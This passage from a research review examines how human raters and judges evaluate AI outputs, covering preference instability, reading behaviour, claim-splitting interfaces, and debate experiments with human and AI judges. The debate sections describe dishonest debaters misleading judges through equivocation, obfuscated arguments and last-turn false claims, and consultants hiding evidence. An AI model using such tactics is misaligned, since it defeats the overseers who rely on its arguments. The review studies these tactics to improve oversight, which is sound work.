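Dandekar and colleagues also limited their analysis to participants who strongly preferred the good driving in two obvious test pairs and reported extreme confidence about it. This left 146 people, whom they later cut to 46 per group, and they counted only those people's extremely confident answers. A thoughtful participant who rarely claims extreme confidence would have contributed little or nothing.

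Judging chatbot answers is harder than either of these tasks. The van game has a price for every event, most adults know what good driving looks like, and a clip takes seconds to watch. Nobody can give a chatbot rater a list of what each sentence is worth. The distinction between partial return and regret matters little for a single answer, because there are no later steps, but it becomes relevant when raters judge part of a longer task. An AI agent that begins by reading a company's code has produced nothing yet, so a rater who looks for results will mark it down, while one who considers its prospects may approve. Raters face the same choice when a chatbot asks a clarifying question.

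### Whether there is a preference to report

The van experiments assume that people have a preference and vary only in how they express it. Ghafouri and colleagues question that assumption, drawing on sixty years of survey research and psychology.

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many people gave almost unrelated answers when asked the same political question months apart. Many of these seemed to be "non-attitudes", answers that people without a stable opinion give to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Survey results change considerably when people can say "I don't know", an option that raters comparing two AI outputs often lack.

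A constructed preference is a judgment that a person forms on the spot from whatever seems relevant. People respond differently to a treatment with a 90% survival rate than to one with an equivalent 10% mortality rate. They also choose one gamble over another and then put a higher price on the one they rejected. These judgments still contain some information. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that if a rater would choose answer A in three contexts out of four, a developer can reasonably treat this as a weak preference for A. They object when the choice depends on something the model should not learn, such as which answer came first.

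Raters with firm preferences can also disagree because they interpret the question differently. One may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third practical enough to act on. A developer who mistakes this for a difference in values might build a separate model for each rater, when a clearer question would have removed the disagreement.

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for unstable answers in the PRISM ratings of AI responses and in a second public dataset, PluriHarms, in which 100 people judged how harmful various requests are on a scale from 0 to 100. They searched for cases in which one person had rated nearly the same thing more than once, and counted two scores as inconsistent if they were at least 15 points apart. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (20%) were inconsistent. The rate was 55% in a robustness check that used a much larger pool of pairs, so the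 estimate depends heavily on which pairs are compared.

They then examined 44 PRISM cases in which the same person gave different scores to an identical reply from the same model. One participant scored "Hi there! How can I help you today?" as 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which a reader could find balanced or evasive. The researchers classed 25 of the cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences and four as confusion or inattention, such as a score of 47 for a reply that repeated the user's message. In the remaining case, they thought the rater had a real but unsettled view.

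This classification rests on the researchers' own reading of the exchanges. They asked whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content, a test that almost guarantees that greetings and similar pleasantries will be classified as non-attitudes, as all 18 such cases were. A rater might also have scored the greeting against livelier or duller alternatives, so 10 and 100 could both have been sincere. The 44 cases were selected for being inconsistent, so they cannot show how common non-attitudes are among all ratings.

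PluriHarms has no repeated requests, so the researchers compared each rater's scores within seven pairs of requests with similar meanings. They judged three of the pairs to be equivalent, yet 16.7% of raters gave scores more than 30 points apart in those pairs. One person gave scores of 100 and 0 to two requests for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems. Large gaps appeared in the scores of 24% of raters for the reactor pair and 22% for a pair about finding weaknesses in software, but only 5% for a pair about the education of executives at Goldman Sachs. Technical language may have made it harder to see that two requests were the same, which would be a case of difficulty of the material. But almost everyone considered the Goldman Sachs questions harmless, so their scores were near zero and could not differ by much.

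### Whether filtering removes noise or people

If some ratings contain little information, a developer may want to drop the raters who produce them. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the PluriHarms requests into themes such as privacy and self-harm, and gave each rater an inconsistency ratio for each theme:

inconsistency ratio = variance of the rater's scores within the theme ÷ variance expected in a random set of the same rater's scores.

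A ratio well below 1 means the rater scores requests on the same theme similarly, while a ratio near 1 means the theme makes no difference to the scores.

They report that filtering out the raters with high ratios reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of requests and moved mean ratings by over 13 points. But the 13.2 points are the gap in mean ratings between the more consistent half of the raters and the less consistent half. If the halves contribute equally, removing the less consistent one raises the overall mean by only half that gap, or 6.6 points.

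The 18.6% comes from simulated panels of five raters. Panels of consistent raters reversed the verdict of panels drawn from all raters on 17 requests, and panels of inconsistent raters did so on 11. The 18.6% may combine both counts, since 28 would be 18.6% of about 150 requests, while 17 alone would be 18.6% of about 91. Small panels also disagree by chance, so measuring the filter's own effect would require comparing it with removing a random half of the raters.

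Even so, the filter clearly favours stricter judgments. Removing the less consistent raters would make the signal clearer if they were only guessing, but if they hold a different view of harm, it discards that view. There is fairly good evidence that these raters belong to no particular group. Ghafouri and colleagues found that race, sex, age, education, income, politics, religion and several psychological measures explained almost none of the variation in the ratio among 97 raters. The ratios also varied smoothly, with no separate cluster of bad raters.

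But people of the same age and politics can still judge differently, and the ratio may be sensitive to that. Suppose Ana and Ben each score five requests about weapons and five about sport. Ana gives every weapons request 90 and every sports request 10. Ben gives 90 to the two weapons requests that ask for instructions and 10 to everything else, including three questions about the history of weapons. Ana's ratio is 0 for both themes. Ben's is 0 for sport but about 1.7 for weapons, because his scores vary more among the weapons requests than across a random selection of requests.

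A filter based on this ratio would drop Ben before Ana, even if he would give the same scores next week. Ben also looks lenient, because his average rating is 26 and Ana's is 50. The ratio can therefore penalise people who draw distinctions within a subject, and those people will tend to see less harm overall. This could explain some of the strong negative correlation in PluriHarms between a rater's inconsistency ratio and average harm rating (r = −0.65), even if no rater guessed. But it cannot explain why someone would score two equivalent reactor requests 100 and 0, so some of the inconsistency is probably real.

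Asking raters the same question twice would distinguish Ben from someone who guesses. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5 to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items between the original and the repeat. By their figures, a 5% repeat rate adds $250 to a $5,000 project. They leave open whether filtering or weighting by consistency improves a reward model.

### How raters read

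A rater with a firm preference still has to find the differences between two answers. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) recorded how people do this. They paid 300 participants $3 each to complete a tutorial and judge ten pairs of chatbot answers by helpfulness. The software blurred all the text except where the participant pointed the mouse, so it could log which words each person uncovered and for how long. Three people judged each of the 1,000 pairs, and a trial contained 356 words on average.

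Participants reread something in 54% of trials. They reread the answer they eventually chose in 38% of trials, the rejected answer in 25% and the user's prompt in 26%. Of those who reread anything, 74% looked at their chosen answer last, perhaps to confirm a decision they had nearly made.

They were also more likely to skip the later parts of an answer. A serious error in the last paragraph therefore affects only the preferences of raters who reach it. If six raters in ten read that far and reject the answer, while the other four like the opening and choose it, the answer loses by 60% to 40%. The reward model is then trained on data that suggest a close contest, even though everyone who read the whole answer rejected it.

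Skipping may well be more common in ordinary rating work, because the researchers told participants to read carefully and left out the longest tenth of the texts. They also discarded trials in which someone uncovered less than 10% of the words, although these were only 1.9% of the total. On the other hand, uncovering text with a mouse is tiresome and could itself lead people to stop early.

Raters also agreed more often when they had reread an answer, and less often when they had spent a long time reading or moved back and forth a lot. This doesn't show that rereading improves judgment. Long reading times may just reflect pairs that are hard to decide, and pushing raters to finish faster would not make those pairs easier.

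Having raters score one answer at a time might reduce the load, but it could also change which answer wins, even if scores are as reliable as choices. In the experiments with gambles, the same people favoured one option when choosing and the other when naming a price. On reliability, de Langis and colleagues cite older research in which pairwise choices were more reliable than ratings, but also a 2025 comparison by Dsouza and Kovatchev that found the two about equally reliable.

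### Splitting answers into claims

Another approach keeps the comparison but makes the text easier to compare. Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *DxHF*, built a screen that uses GPT-4 to split every sentence in each answer into short claims, each containing one piece of information. For example, a sentence about an actor who has also written and directed two short films becomes separate claims about acting, writing and directing. A second model estimates how relevant each claim is to the conversation, and the screen shows the less relevant ones in paler grey. Lines labelled with a keyword connect similar claims in the two answers. The rater can still see both original texts.

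In a test of the screen, 160 native English speakers each judged five pairs with it and five with a plain side-by-side display. Accuracy meant agreement with the preference labels these pairs already had in a dataset from Anthropic. Using the screen raised accuracy from 61.6% to 66.3% (p = 0.03) and added 18 seconds to the average comparison.

Excluding answers given with complete certainty raised the gain to 6.4 points. This fits the researchers' expectation that splitting a task into parts helps people most when they are unsure. But participants reported their certainty after using each screen, and the screen may have affected how certain they felt.

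A gain of 4.7 points means one more match with the existing label in about every 21 comparisons. It also raises the lead over chance from 11.6 points to 16.3, and the number of answers needed to settle a question falls with the square of that lead. If accuracy is similar from pair to pair, a developer could get the same certainty from about half as many raters. Even with the extra 18 seconds per comparison, this would reduce total rater time whenever an ordinary comparison takes longer than about 19 seconds. If accuracy varies a lot, the saving could disappear, because on some pairs most raters may disagree with the label however many of them answer.

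The study had 160 participants but only ten pairs of answers, so it gives reasonable evidence that the screen helps different people, but much weaker evidence that it helps with different answers. Shi and colleagues also excluded short answers, pairs whose answers differed in length by more than 30 words, and questions that called for professional knowledge. These choices isolate the effort of reading, but they leave out pairs where raters might favour the longer answer or be unable to judge the content.

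In a further test, 36 people each made three comparisons with the full screen, three with the connecting lines removed and three with the grey shading removed. Accuracy was 66.7%, 65.7% and 63.0% respectively. With 108 comparisons per version, these results are too close together to show which feature matters, though participants rated the full version the most useful. In the main study, some had found the extra information distracting, and several said they would use the claims for complicated questions and the plain display for simple ones.

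### What a list of claims can hide

Shi and colleagues say that their screen suits factual and task-oriented comparisons but is poorly suited to judging tone, style or coherence. Two answers to someone whose father has just died may make the same claims, yet one may be much colder. An argument may contradict itself even though each claim looks reasonable alone. One participant warned that a person using the screen might never read the text as a whole, and so miss the overall impression it gives.

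Splitting can also separate a statement from its conditions. Suppose an answer says a painkiller is safe for most adults but not for people with kidney disease. The software might turn this into two claims and show the second in pale grey, because the user never mentioned kidneys. The warning would still be on the screen, but the rater would be less likely to notice it.

Every rater who used the screen would see the same warning in grey, so they would tend to make the same mistakes. Shi and colleagues recognise that the model that chooses what to emphasise could introduce its own bias. They tried to limit this by keeping the claims close to the original wording and order, and by letting raters hide them. A developer could also ask raters to judge tone and coherence before showing them the claims, and check a sample of the greyed-out claims for anything important.

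None of this helps a rater who cannot tell whether a claim is true. Putting a statement about contract law on its own line makes it easier to find, but a layperson still can't check it. That rater needs evidence or an argument from someone who knows more. In a debate between AI systems, each side has an incentive to point out the other's mistakes.

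## Human judges of AI debates

A layperson who cannot tell whether a claim about contract law is true may still notice when one lawyer catches another in a mistake. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a way of training AI systems based on this hope. Two AI systems, the debaters, each answer the same question and then take turns making short statements. A person, the judge, decides which debater said the most useful true things, and that debater wins while the other loses. Training makes both better at winning, and afterwards developers can use the answers without holding a debate.

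The proposal depends on the claim that lying in such a game is harder than refuting a lie. If so, debaters do best by being honest, and the judge only has to follow the argument. Irving and colleagues compare this to the board game Go. A novice cannot tell whether a professional's move is good, but can watch two professionals play on from it and count the score at the end.

Another of their examples involves counting prime numbers. Suppose a debater, Alice, says that there are 78,498 primes below one million, and the judge has no time to count them. Alice must also say how many lie in each half of the range, and the judge checks that the two figures add up to her total. If the total is wrong, at least one half must be wrong, and her opponent Bob says which. Alice then splits that half, and the process repeats. After about 20 splits they are arguing over a single number. The judge has done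 about 20 additions and checked whether one number is prime, instead of testing a million.

In complexity theory terms, a debate judge limited to quick checks can settle any question in the class PSPACE, which contains the problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. The result assumes perfect debaters and a judge who never makes mistakes. Irving and colleagues treat it as an analogy and say that only experiments can show whether people are good enough judges.

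### What the judge has to understand

"AI Safety via Debate" gives an example of a debate in ordinary language, about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. They continue until one of them can say nothing more to change the judge's mind.

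A person needs to know some unusual rules to judge a debate well. If Alice had answered Bali with "Wait, no, Hawaii!", she should lose, even if Hawaii is the best destination of all, because Bali was a sufficient reply to Alaska. A debater also needs to expose only one flaw, even if the opponent made several other points. Competitive debating, by contrast, penalises speakers who leave arguments unanswered. Irving and colleagues expect that judges may find the one-flaw rule unintuitive and may still believe an emotionally convincing point after the debater who made it has misled them elsewhere. They therefore think judges may need explicit instruction.

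The judge must also understand the evidence. Two weeks is soon enough only if the trip is more than two weeks away, and Bob may be wrong about the passport service.

Finally, the judge has to reason about what each debater wants. Irving and colleagues built a website where two people could see a photograph of a cat or a dog and argue about it to a judge who couldn't see it. Each debater could reveal one pixel. If Alice falsely claims that a pixel is green because it belongs to the cat's eye, Bob can reveal the pixel and win. If he doesn't reveal it, the judge should conclude that the pixel is green. A judge who thinks Bob forgot will miss the most useful information in the debate. Debate therefore makes the material easier to judge partly by giving the judge a harder procedure to follow.

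Irving and colleagues also doubted judges because people tend to accept arguments whose conclusions they already believe, which psychologists call belief bias. A debate might also run to 100 statements when the judge can keep only three in mind at a time. If a question was too hard for people to judge, Irving and colleagues saw no harm in debaters admitting that they could not settle it, but warned that successful lies could be disastrous.

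### The case for testing debate on people

The only formal experiment in "AI Safety via Debate" used an image classifier as the judge. Two programs argued about which digit a hidden image showed and took turns revealing pixels to the classifier. It was right 59.4% of the time when it saw six random pixels and 88.9% when the debaters chose them. This shows that the game can favour honesty, but not that it would with human judges, who may have opinions to defend or misunderstand the instructions.

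In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), Geoffrey Irving and the philosopher Amanda Askell argued that researchers should study the human side of debate without waiting for better AI. Language models of the time could not hold a useful debate, so people could play the debaters as well as the judge. Irving and Askell wanted to know how well people judge by default, whether researchers can identify good judges, whether people who judge well in one subject also judge well in others, and whether training helps. These questions matter because, as *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) summarises their view, debate improves on a judge's own ability only if that ability is above some minimum, and below it better debaters might only be better at misleading the judge.

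### New rules and what they asked of judges

Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano reported in 2020 on debates of this kind at OpenAI. The questions were mostly simple but counterintuitive ones from the book *Thinking Physics*, according to *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023). Dishonest debaters found ways to avoid losing, so Barnes and Christiano changed the rules.

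One trick was to use a word in two senses. Suppose the question is what happens to the water level in a swimming pool when someone in a small boat drops a stone overboard. The level falls, because the stone displaces its own weight of water in the boat but only its own volume on the bottom. A dishonest debater could argue that the level stays the same because the stone "displaces its share of water" in both cases, using "share" to mean weight in one sentence and volume in the next.

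Cross-examination is a remedy for this. At any point, a debater may erase the opponent's memory of the debate and ask whether a statement such as "a stone on the bottom displaces less than its own weight of water" is true. The opponent has to answer without knowing how the answer will be used, and the answer then counts in the main debate. The judge must remember it, treat it as binding and notice when a later statement contradicts it. The rule suits AI debaters much better than human ones, because human memories can't be erased.

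Barnes and Christiano also had debaters break an argument into smaller claims, and the opponent picked one to dispute. This keeps the debate short, but the judge has to accept the undisputed claims for the sake of argument and decide the whole question on one detail. Another rule let a debater give up some of the reward in exchange for an extra round. Without this rule, a debater could save a false claim for the last turn, when the opponent could not reply. The main drawback for the judge is that a debate may run longer than expected.

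No rule solved what Barnes called the obfuscated arguments problem. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) describes it as a debater defending a wrong answer with an argument so long and complicated that the honest debater has no short rebuttal. Suppose the argument has 100 steps, one is false, and neither debater knows which. The honest debater is sure the conclusion is wrong but has to pick one step to dispute, with a 1% chance of picking the false one. The other 99% of the time, the judge sees the dishonest debater successfully defend a true statement.

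Judges can't guard against hidden flaws by distrusting every long argument, because some correct answers need one. They also learn little from checking a few steps. If each of 100 steps independently has a 99% chance of being true, any step they check will probably be fine, but the chance that all 100 are true is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. More training would not help judges much either, since even the honest debater cannot find the flaw.

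Michael and colleagues responded by asking judges for probabilities instead of a simple verdict, so a judge who can't follow the debate can answer 50%. This leaves some questions undecided, but it keeps guesses from being counted as verdicts, as long as judges realise when they can't follow.

### Trials with hidden stories

Several trials used QuALITY, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions about long passages such as short stories. In 2022 Parrish and colleagues asked people who knew a story to write one argument for the right answer and one for a wrong answer. The judges had only a short time to look at the story. Reading the arguments did not make them more accurate, but seeing extracts that a person had chosen from the story did. A second trial added a round of counter-arguments, and again judges did about as well without the arguments. Recchia and colleagues have since tried one-turn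 debates as an aid for people checking AI answers.

Michael and colleagues let human debaters read a story but hid it from the judge, who saw only the debaters' arguments and short, verified quotations. The judge could also question the debaters. They compared debate with consultancy, in which one adviser argues to the judge for a single answer. That answer was correct half the time, so the judge could not rely on simply agreeing. Judges were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% after consultancies, although the consultancies were longer.

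The judges' mistakes had different causes in debates and consultancies. In 46% of the wrong verdicts after debates, the honest debater had made an error. In 52% of those after consultancies, the adviser had kept the relevant evidence obscure. More skilful debaters should make fewer errors, but more skilful advisers should be better at hiding evidence.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) found this pattern with AI debaters on the same kind of question. Judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants became more persuasive. Human judges answered 88% of questions correctly after debates, compared with 60% for people who had neither the story nor any arguments. The judges' stated confidence was also closer to their accuracy after debates than after consultancies.

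These results conflict less with Parrish and colleagues' than they seem to. Parrish and colleagues' judges could read part of the story, so any time they spent on the arguments was time away from it. The later judges saw none of the story and started close to guessing, so almost any honest evidence would help them. They could also ask questions and rely on verified quotations. Extracts helped judges in Parrish and colleagues' first trial, which suggests that the quotations explain much of the later improvement. The later studies also compared debate with consultancy, whereas Parrish and colleagues compared arguments with no arguments. Debate can do better than consultancy because it helps the judge or because a lone adviser does harm.

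All of these trials measure what happens when judges lack information. A judge who can't see a story can still understand any sentence quoted from it. But a layperson judging a debate about category theory can read every word and still not know what a functor is, and quotations would not help. Irving and colleagues hoped that debaters could reduce such disputes to a logical step simple enough to check without knowing the terms, but they said they were unsure whether people can do this reliably.

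### Judges who already have an opinion

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) chose COVID-19, a subject on which many people have strong views, unlike a story they have never read. They recruited 34 people in the United States with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics, who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks were ineffective.

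Each judge saw a claim that experts had already checked, for example that homemade cloth masks block fewer aerosols than surgical ones, and said whether it was true and how confident they were. They then went through three rounds with either two AI debaters or one AI consultant, all of them OpenAI's GPT-4o. The AI could cite reliable and unreliable websites, but the judge could not open them. The judge had to write a reply of at least 50 characters after each round and gave a second verdict, with reasons, at the end. Each claim took about 11 minutes. The table shows the share of correct verdicts before and after the three rounds.

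| Judges | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Judges were ten points more accurate after debate than after consultancy. Debate raised its judges' accuracy by 6.9 points over their own initial judgments, while consultancy lowered its judges' accuracy by 1.4 points. The remaining 1.8 points of the gap reflect the debate judges' higher initial accuracy.

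Rahman and colleagues emphasise that debate's accuracy advantage over consultancy was 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for sceptics. Debate improved both groups' accuracy by about seven points, so this difference is not evidence that debate works better on people who already trust mainstream science. The difference came from consultancy, which made mainstream judges less accurate and sceptics more accurate. The sceptics' 4.7 points could be chance (p = 0.2), and so could the difference between the groups (p = 0.13).

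The consultant did the most damage when it was wrong and the judge had been right. In these sessions, only 39.5% of mainstream judges kept or returned to the correct answer, compared with 60.9% of sceptics. Perhaps people who usually defer to experts also defer to a confident adviser with citations, though the trial did not test this. Mainstream judges abandoned a correct answer less often when they also saw the opposing case, doing so in 8.6% of all debates compared with 22.9% of all consultancies.

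Consultancy also made judges worse at judging how much they knew. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a person's stated confidence and the outcome, where lower is better. Debate judges improved from 0.272 to 0.231, while consultancy judges went from 0.266 to 0.335, worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by always saying 50%. Judges in both conditions remained overconfident, especially when they were more than 80% sure. Asking for probabilities, as Michael and colleagues did, therefore only partly protects against confused judges.

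In the published version of the paper, Rahman and colleagues also report results for climate change claims. They put debate's advantage for human judges at 4 to 10 points across the two subjects. The advantage was 10 points for COVID-19 claims, so it was apparently smaller for climate claims.

### Who becomes a judge

Rahman and colleagues surveyed 650 people to find their judges. They shortlisted a demographically balanced group of 158 who had answered clearly and consistently, then cut it to 68 based on how thoroughly people responded and how long they took. The trial needed people with definite views on COVID-19, so many of the 650 were presumably excluded for reasons unrelated to ability. But the later cuts favoured people who write well and take their time.

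All 68 judges took part in the consultancies. The researchers then picked 51 of them for the debates, preferring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges were therefore better on average, and they had already practised on several claims. If the 17 who were left out had done a quarter of the consultancies and been right half the time, the other 51 would have averaged 63.3% in consultancy rather than 60.0%. Selection would then account for about a third of debate's ten-point advantage. The debate judges' first verdicts were only slightly more accurate, so they probably did not know much more about COVID-19, but they may still have been better at using an argument. Randomly assigning people to debate or consultancy would have removed this doubt.

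An organisation could be selective about its judges. Irving and colleagues suggest giving more weight to people who do well on independent tests, and cite research in which cognitive ability and open-mindedness partly predicted resistance to belief bias. They also suggest teaching people to judge, or taking a majority vote. This is reasonable for factual claims, because the organisation can test its judges on questions with known answers and see whether selection or training made them more accurate.

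Questions about values have no answer key, and selecting judges for them carries the same risk as OpenAI's screening of raters. In a debate about whether a chatbot should discuss assisted dying, choosing educated and patient judges also selects for whatever opinions such people tend to share.

Good judges would also have to resist influences that have nothing to do with the argument. In *A Data Blueprint for Adjudicating AI Debate*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues list several for researchers to study, including anchoring on whatever comes first and the halo effect, in which an impressive source or technical language makes everything else seem more believable. They point out that even professional judges, with years of legal training, vary a great deal and rely on mental shortcuts. They propose recording each debate with the judge's reasons so researchers can trace which features changed the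 verdict.

### Letting an AI model judge

If good human judges are scarce, a model could do most of the judging. Irving and colleagues expected this in 2018, because training needs far more debates than people have time to judge. They proposed training a model to predict human verdicts and comparing its verdicts with people's on some of the debates. People would still set the standard for the model's judgments, but a small, well-trained group might be enough.

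Rahman and colleagues tested AI judges on the same COVID-19 claims. GPT-4o was right 69.8% of the time after a debate, almost exactly as often as the human judges. Its accuracy was 78.5% when the researchers had it imitate a real participant, using details such as the person's age, politics and beliefs, and gave the debaters the same details.

This is a good result for accuracy, but after debates the AI judge agreed with the people it was imitating only 66.1% of the time. Two judges who are right 78.5% and 70.1% of the time, and whose mistakes are unrelated, would agree on about 61% of true-or-false claims (0.785 × 0.701 + 0.215 × 0.299). A person's profile therefore gave the model little information about which claims that person would get wrong. This hardly matters if the purpose is to find out whether a claim is true, but it means the AI judge's verdicts don't show what people would accept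 after hearing both sides.

Using more human judges might also improve accuracy. If three judges were each right 70.1% of the time and made unrelated mistakes, their majority verdict would be right 78.5% of the time, as often as the AI judge. In practice the true figure would be lower, because a misleading argument that fools one person tends to fool others. Three judges would also need a combined 33 minutes per claim.

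### How able an AI judge has to be

Researchers can also use AI judges to look for the minimum ability that Irving and Askell described, since they can show the same debates to stronger and weaker models. Elasky and Nakasako, of the group Palaestra Research, at first found that debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions. In one format, two models each wrote a solution to a coding problem and defended it. On one set of problems where both solutions were wrong, the judge was right 11% of the time after a debate and 62% after consultancy. Their explanation is that two confident debaters answering each other's objections make it look as though one of them must be right.

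*When does debate help a weak judge?* uses a different debate format. One model, the proposer, gives a solution. A second, the critic, decides whether it agrees with the solution and argues for its view. The two may then exchange rebuttals, and a weaker model judges whether the solution is correct. In consultancy, the proposer defends its solution without a critic. The experiments were extended to mathematics in June 2026.

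The scores below are macro-F1 scores, which average how well the judge recognises correct solutions and how well it recognises wrong ones. A perfect judge scores 1. If 60% of solutions were correct, a judge that approved everything would be 60% accurate but would score only 0.375. Each row names the debating model first and the judging model second.

| Task and models | Full debate | Opening speeches only | Consultancy | Solution alone |
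|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic, Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 0.906 | 0.896 | 0.766 | 0.719 |
| Logic, Claude Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 0.773 | 0.761 | 0.615 | 0.621 |
| Maths, Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.690 | 0.709 | 0.535 | 0.641 |
| Maths, gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.746 | 0.727 | 0.682 | 0.750 |
| Maths, Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.575 | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 |
| Code, Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.833 | 0.846 | 0.692 | 0.661 |
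| Code, gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.791 | 0.773 | 0.777 | 0.789 |
| Code, Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.739 | 0.752 | 0.741 | 0.729 |

Palaestra concluded that debate helped in five of the eight pairings and failed with the weaker judges. Those judges tended to summarise the arguments instead of checking them, and made elementary arithmetic mistakes when they did check. Debate also did little for judges that were already as good as the critic at judging correctness. The minimum ability a judge needed to benefit from debate depended on the task. The gpt-oss judge scored higher with debate than with consultancy in mathematics, but gained almost nothing in code.

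The last column suggests a more cautious reading, because only four pairings had a clear gain from full debate over showing the judge the solution. In mathematics, the gpt-oss judge did as well without any debate, and the weakest judge did better without it.

Rebuttals added very little. Opening speeches alone scored within 0.02 of the full debate in every pairing but one, and in that one the full debate did worse. Most of the benefit seems to have come from learning what the critic thought. With the larger Qwen models, the judge was right about 88% of the time when the critic was right and 47% when the critic was wrong. Some of that gap must arise because the problems critics get wrong are harder, but Palaestra suggests that the judges were largely accepting the critic's view without scrutiny.

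If human judges behave the same way, designers could drop the rebuttals and give judges much less to read. The closest evidence from people comes from Parrish and colleagues, who found no benefit from either one round of argument or two, but their debaters had no verified quotations and their judges could see some of the story. People may also use later rounds in ways an AI judge doesn't need, such as to ask what a word means. But people get tired, and raters comparing chatbot answers often skip the later parts, so judges could learn less from a long exchange of rebuttals than from two short speeches.

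The minimum ability human judges need is also unknown. Rahman and colleagues' judges exceeded it on average for claims about masks and vaccines, but they were a selected group and the claims were one sentence long. Palaestra's problems had definite answers, and its critic could agree with the proposer, so the judge never faced a debater who had to defend a falsehood. No one had trained these models to persuade a particular audience, either. Debaters trained against human judges for millions of rounds would find whatever those judges fail to check, including habits that a trial with a few dozen volunteers would never reveal.

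## Research guidance for people checking AI answers

A debate judge depends on the debaters to expose each other's mistakes. Someone checking an AI's answer can also search for mistakes independently, and an AI system could suggest what to look up. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, tested whether such suggestions help people tell right answers from wrong ones.

### The experiment

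The researchers recruited 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom through Upwork. Each person answered 48 two-choice questions, 12 each on contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation into Lojban, a constructed language. OpenAI's GPT-4 had already answered every question and was right on nine of the 12 in each subject. The participants knew only that its answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time".

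For each question, participants first moved a slider to show how likely they thought each answer was. They then read GPT-4's answer and reasoning. Half of them, chosen at random, also read six research questions that GPT-4 had written to help people check that answer, each marked with a priority. Everyone moved the slider again, spent about 20 minutes researching online without AI tools, and gave a final estimate.

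In an example from the extended version of Recchia and colleagues' paper, participants had to choose the better Lojban translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry". The options differed in one word, "klaku" or "krixa", and GPT-4 chose "klaku" on the grounds that "krixa" means "scream". Two of its suggested questions were about the meanings of these words, which were worth looking up. Two others were about phrases that appear in both options, so the answers could not favour either one. A participant who looked up these phrases and found that GPT-4 had translated them correctly might still have trusted its choice more.

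In open consultancy, the adviser argues for the answer it favours. Someone who always agreed with GPT-4 would score 75%, compared with 50% for someone who always agreed with the adviser in Michael and colleagues' consultancies, so any checking method has a much higher score to beat.

### Accuracy with and without guidance

| Participants | Number | With guidance | Without guidance | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
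| All | 106 | 73% | 74% | 0.19 |
| First wave | 67 | 72% | 74% | 0.027 |
| Second wave | 39 | 75% | 74% | 0.54 |

The guidance did not improve accuracy. Both groups scored slightly below the 75% they would have scored by accepting every answer without doing some 16 hours of research. The researchers had planned the experiment to detect an improvement of about eight points, but scores varied so little that it gave a more precise estimate. The true effect is probably between a loss of three points and a gain of one.

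In the first wave, people with guidance did significantly worse, by about one question in 48. The researchers then changed the pay and the instructions. First-wave participants earned $17.50 per question whether or not they were right, and those who finished early had to spend the remaining time verifying GPT-4's claims. Second-wave participants earned an extra $15 for each correct answer and could stop once they felt more research would not help. Either change might have removed the harm, but the difference between the waves is also small enough to be chance. People without guidance scored 74% in both waves, so low stakes probably do not explain why they missed GPT-4's errors.

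A separate group of ten people researched the questions without seeing any AI answer and averaged 73%. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people in the main experiment, and two others scored 50% and 58%. The standard deviation was 12 points in this group, compared with 4 among people who saw GPT-4's answer without guidance. If everyone had an independent 74% chance of answering each question correctly, luck alone would produce a standard deviation of about 6 points. The 4-point figure is lower than that, which suggests that people who saw the answers tended to be wrong on the same questions, presumably those GPT-4 got wrong. A majority vote would not correct such shared mistakes. The group that worked without AI answers is only weak evidence because it was small and not randomly assigned, but it does show that some laypeople could answer these questions well.

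### Confidence in wrong answers

After their research, participants were on average more confident in GPT-4's answer than before, even when the answer was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour information that supports what one already believes. Automation bias is the more specific tendency to assume that a machine is right and pay too little attention to contrary information. One participant found "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI" and wrongly concluded that the answer must be correct.

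Some increase in confidence is reasonable when a search turns up no contradiction. Suppose the AI is right 75% of the time, and research exposes 40% of its wrong answers but never casts doubt on a right one. Someone who finds no contradiction should raise their confidence to

0.75 / (0.75 + 0.25 × 0.6) ≈ 83%.

Six in ten people researching a wrong answer would therefore have good reason to trust it more. The other four would find the error and lose all confidence in the answer, so average confidence in wrong answers would fall from 75% to 50%. In the experiment it rose, which is good evidence that people handled the research badly but does not establish confirmation bias as the cause. The websites they found may have been misleading, or participants may have trusted GPT-4 too little at first and then corrected for it. Having a larger group research the same questions without an AI answer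 would help separate these possibilities.

The research had some value, because participants moved less towards GPT-4's answer when it was wrong than when it was right. The guidance reduced this difference, because people who had it moved less towards right answers than people who did not, but just as far towards wrong ones.

### Why the guidance did not help

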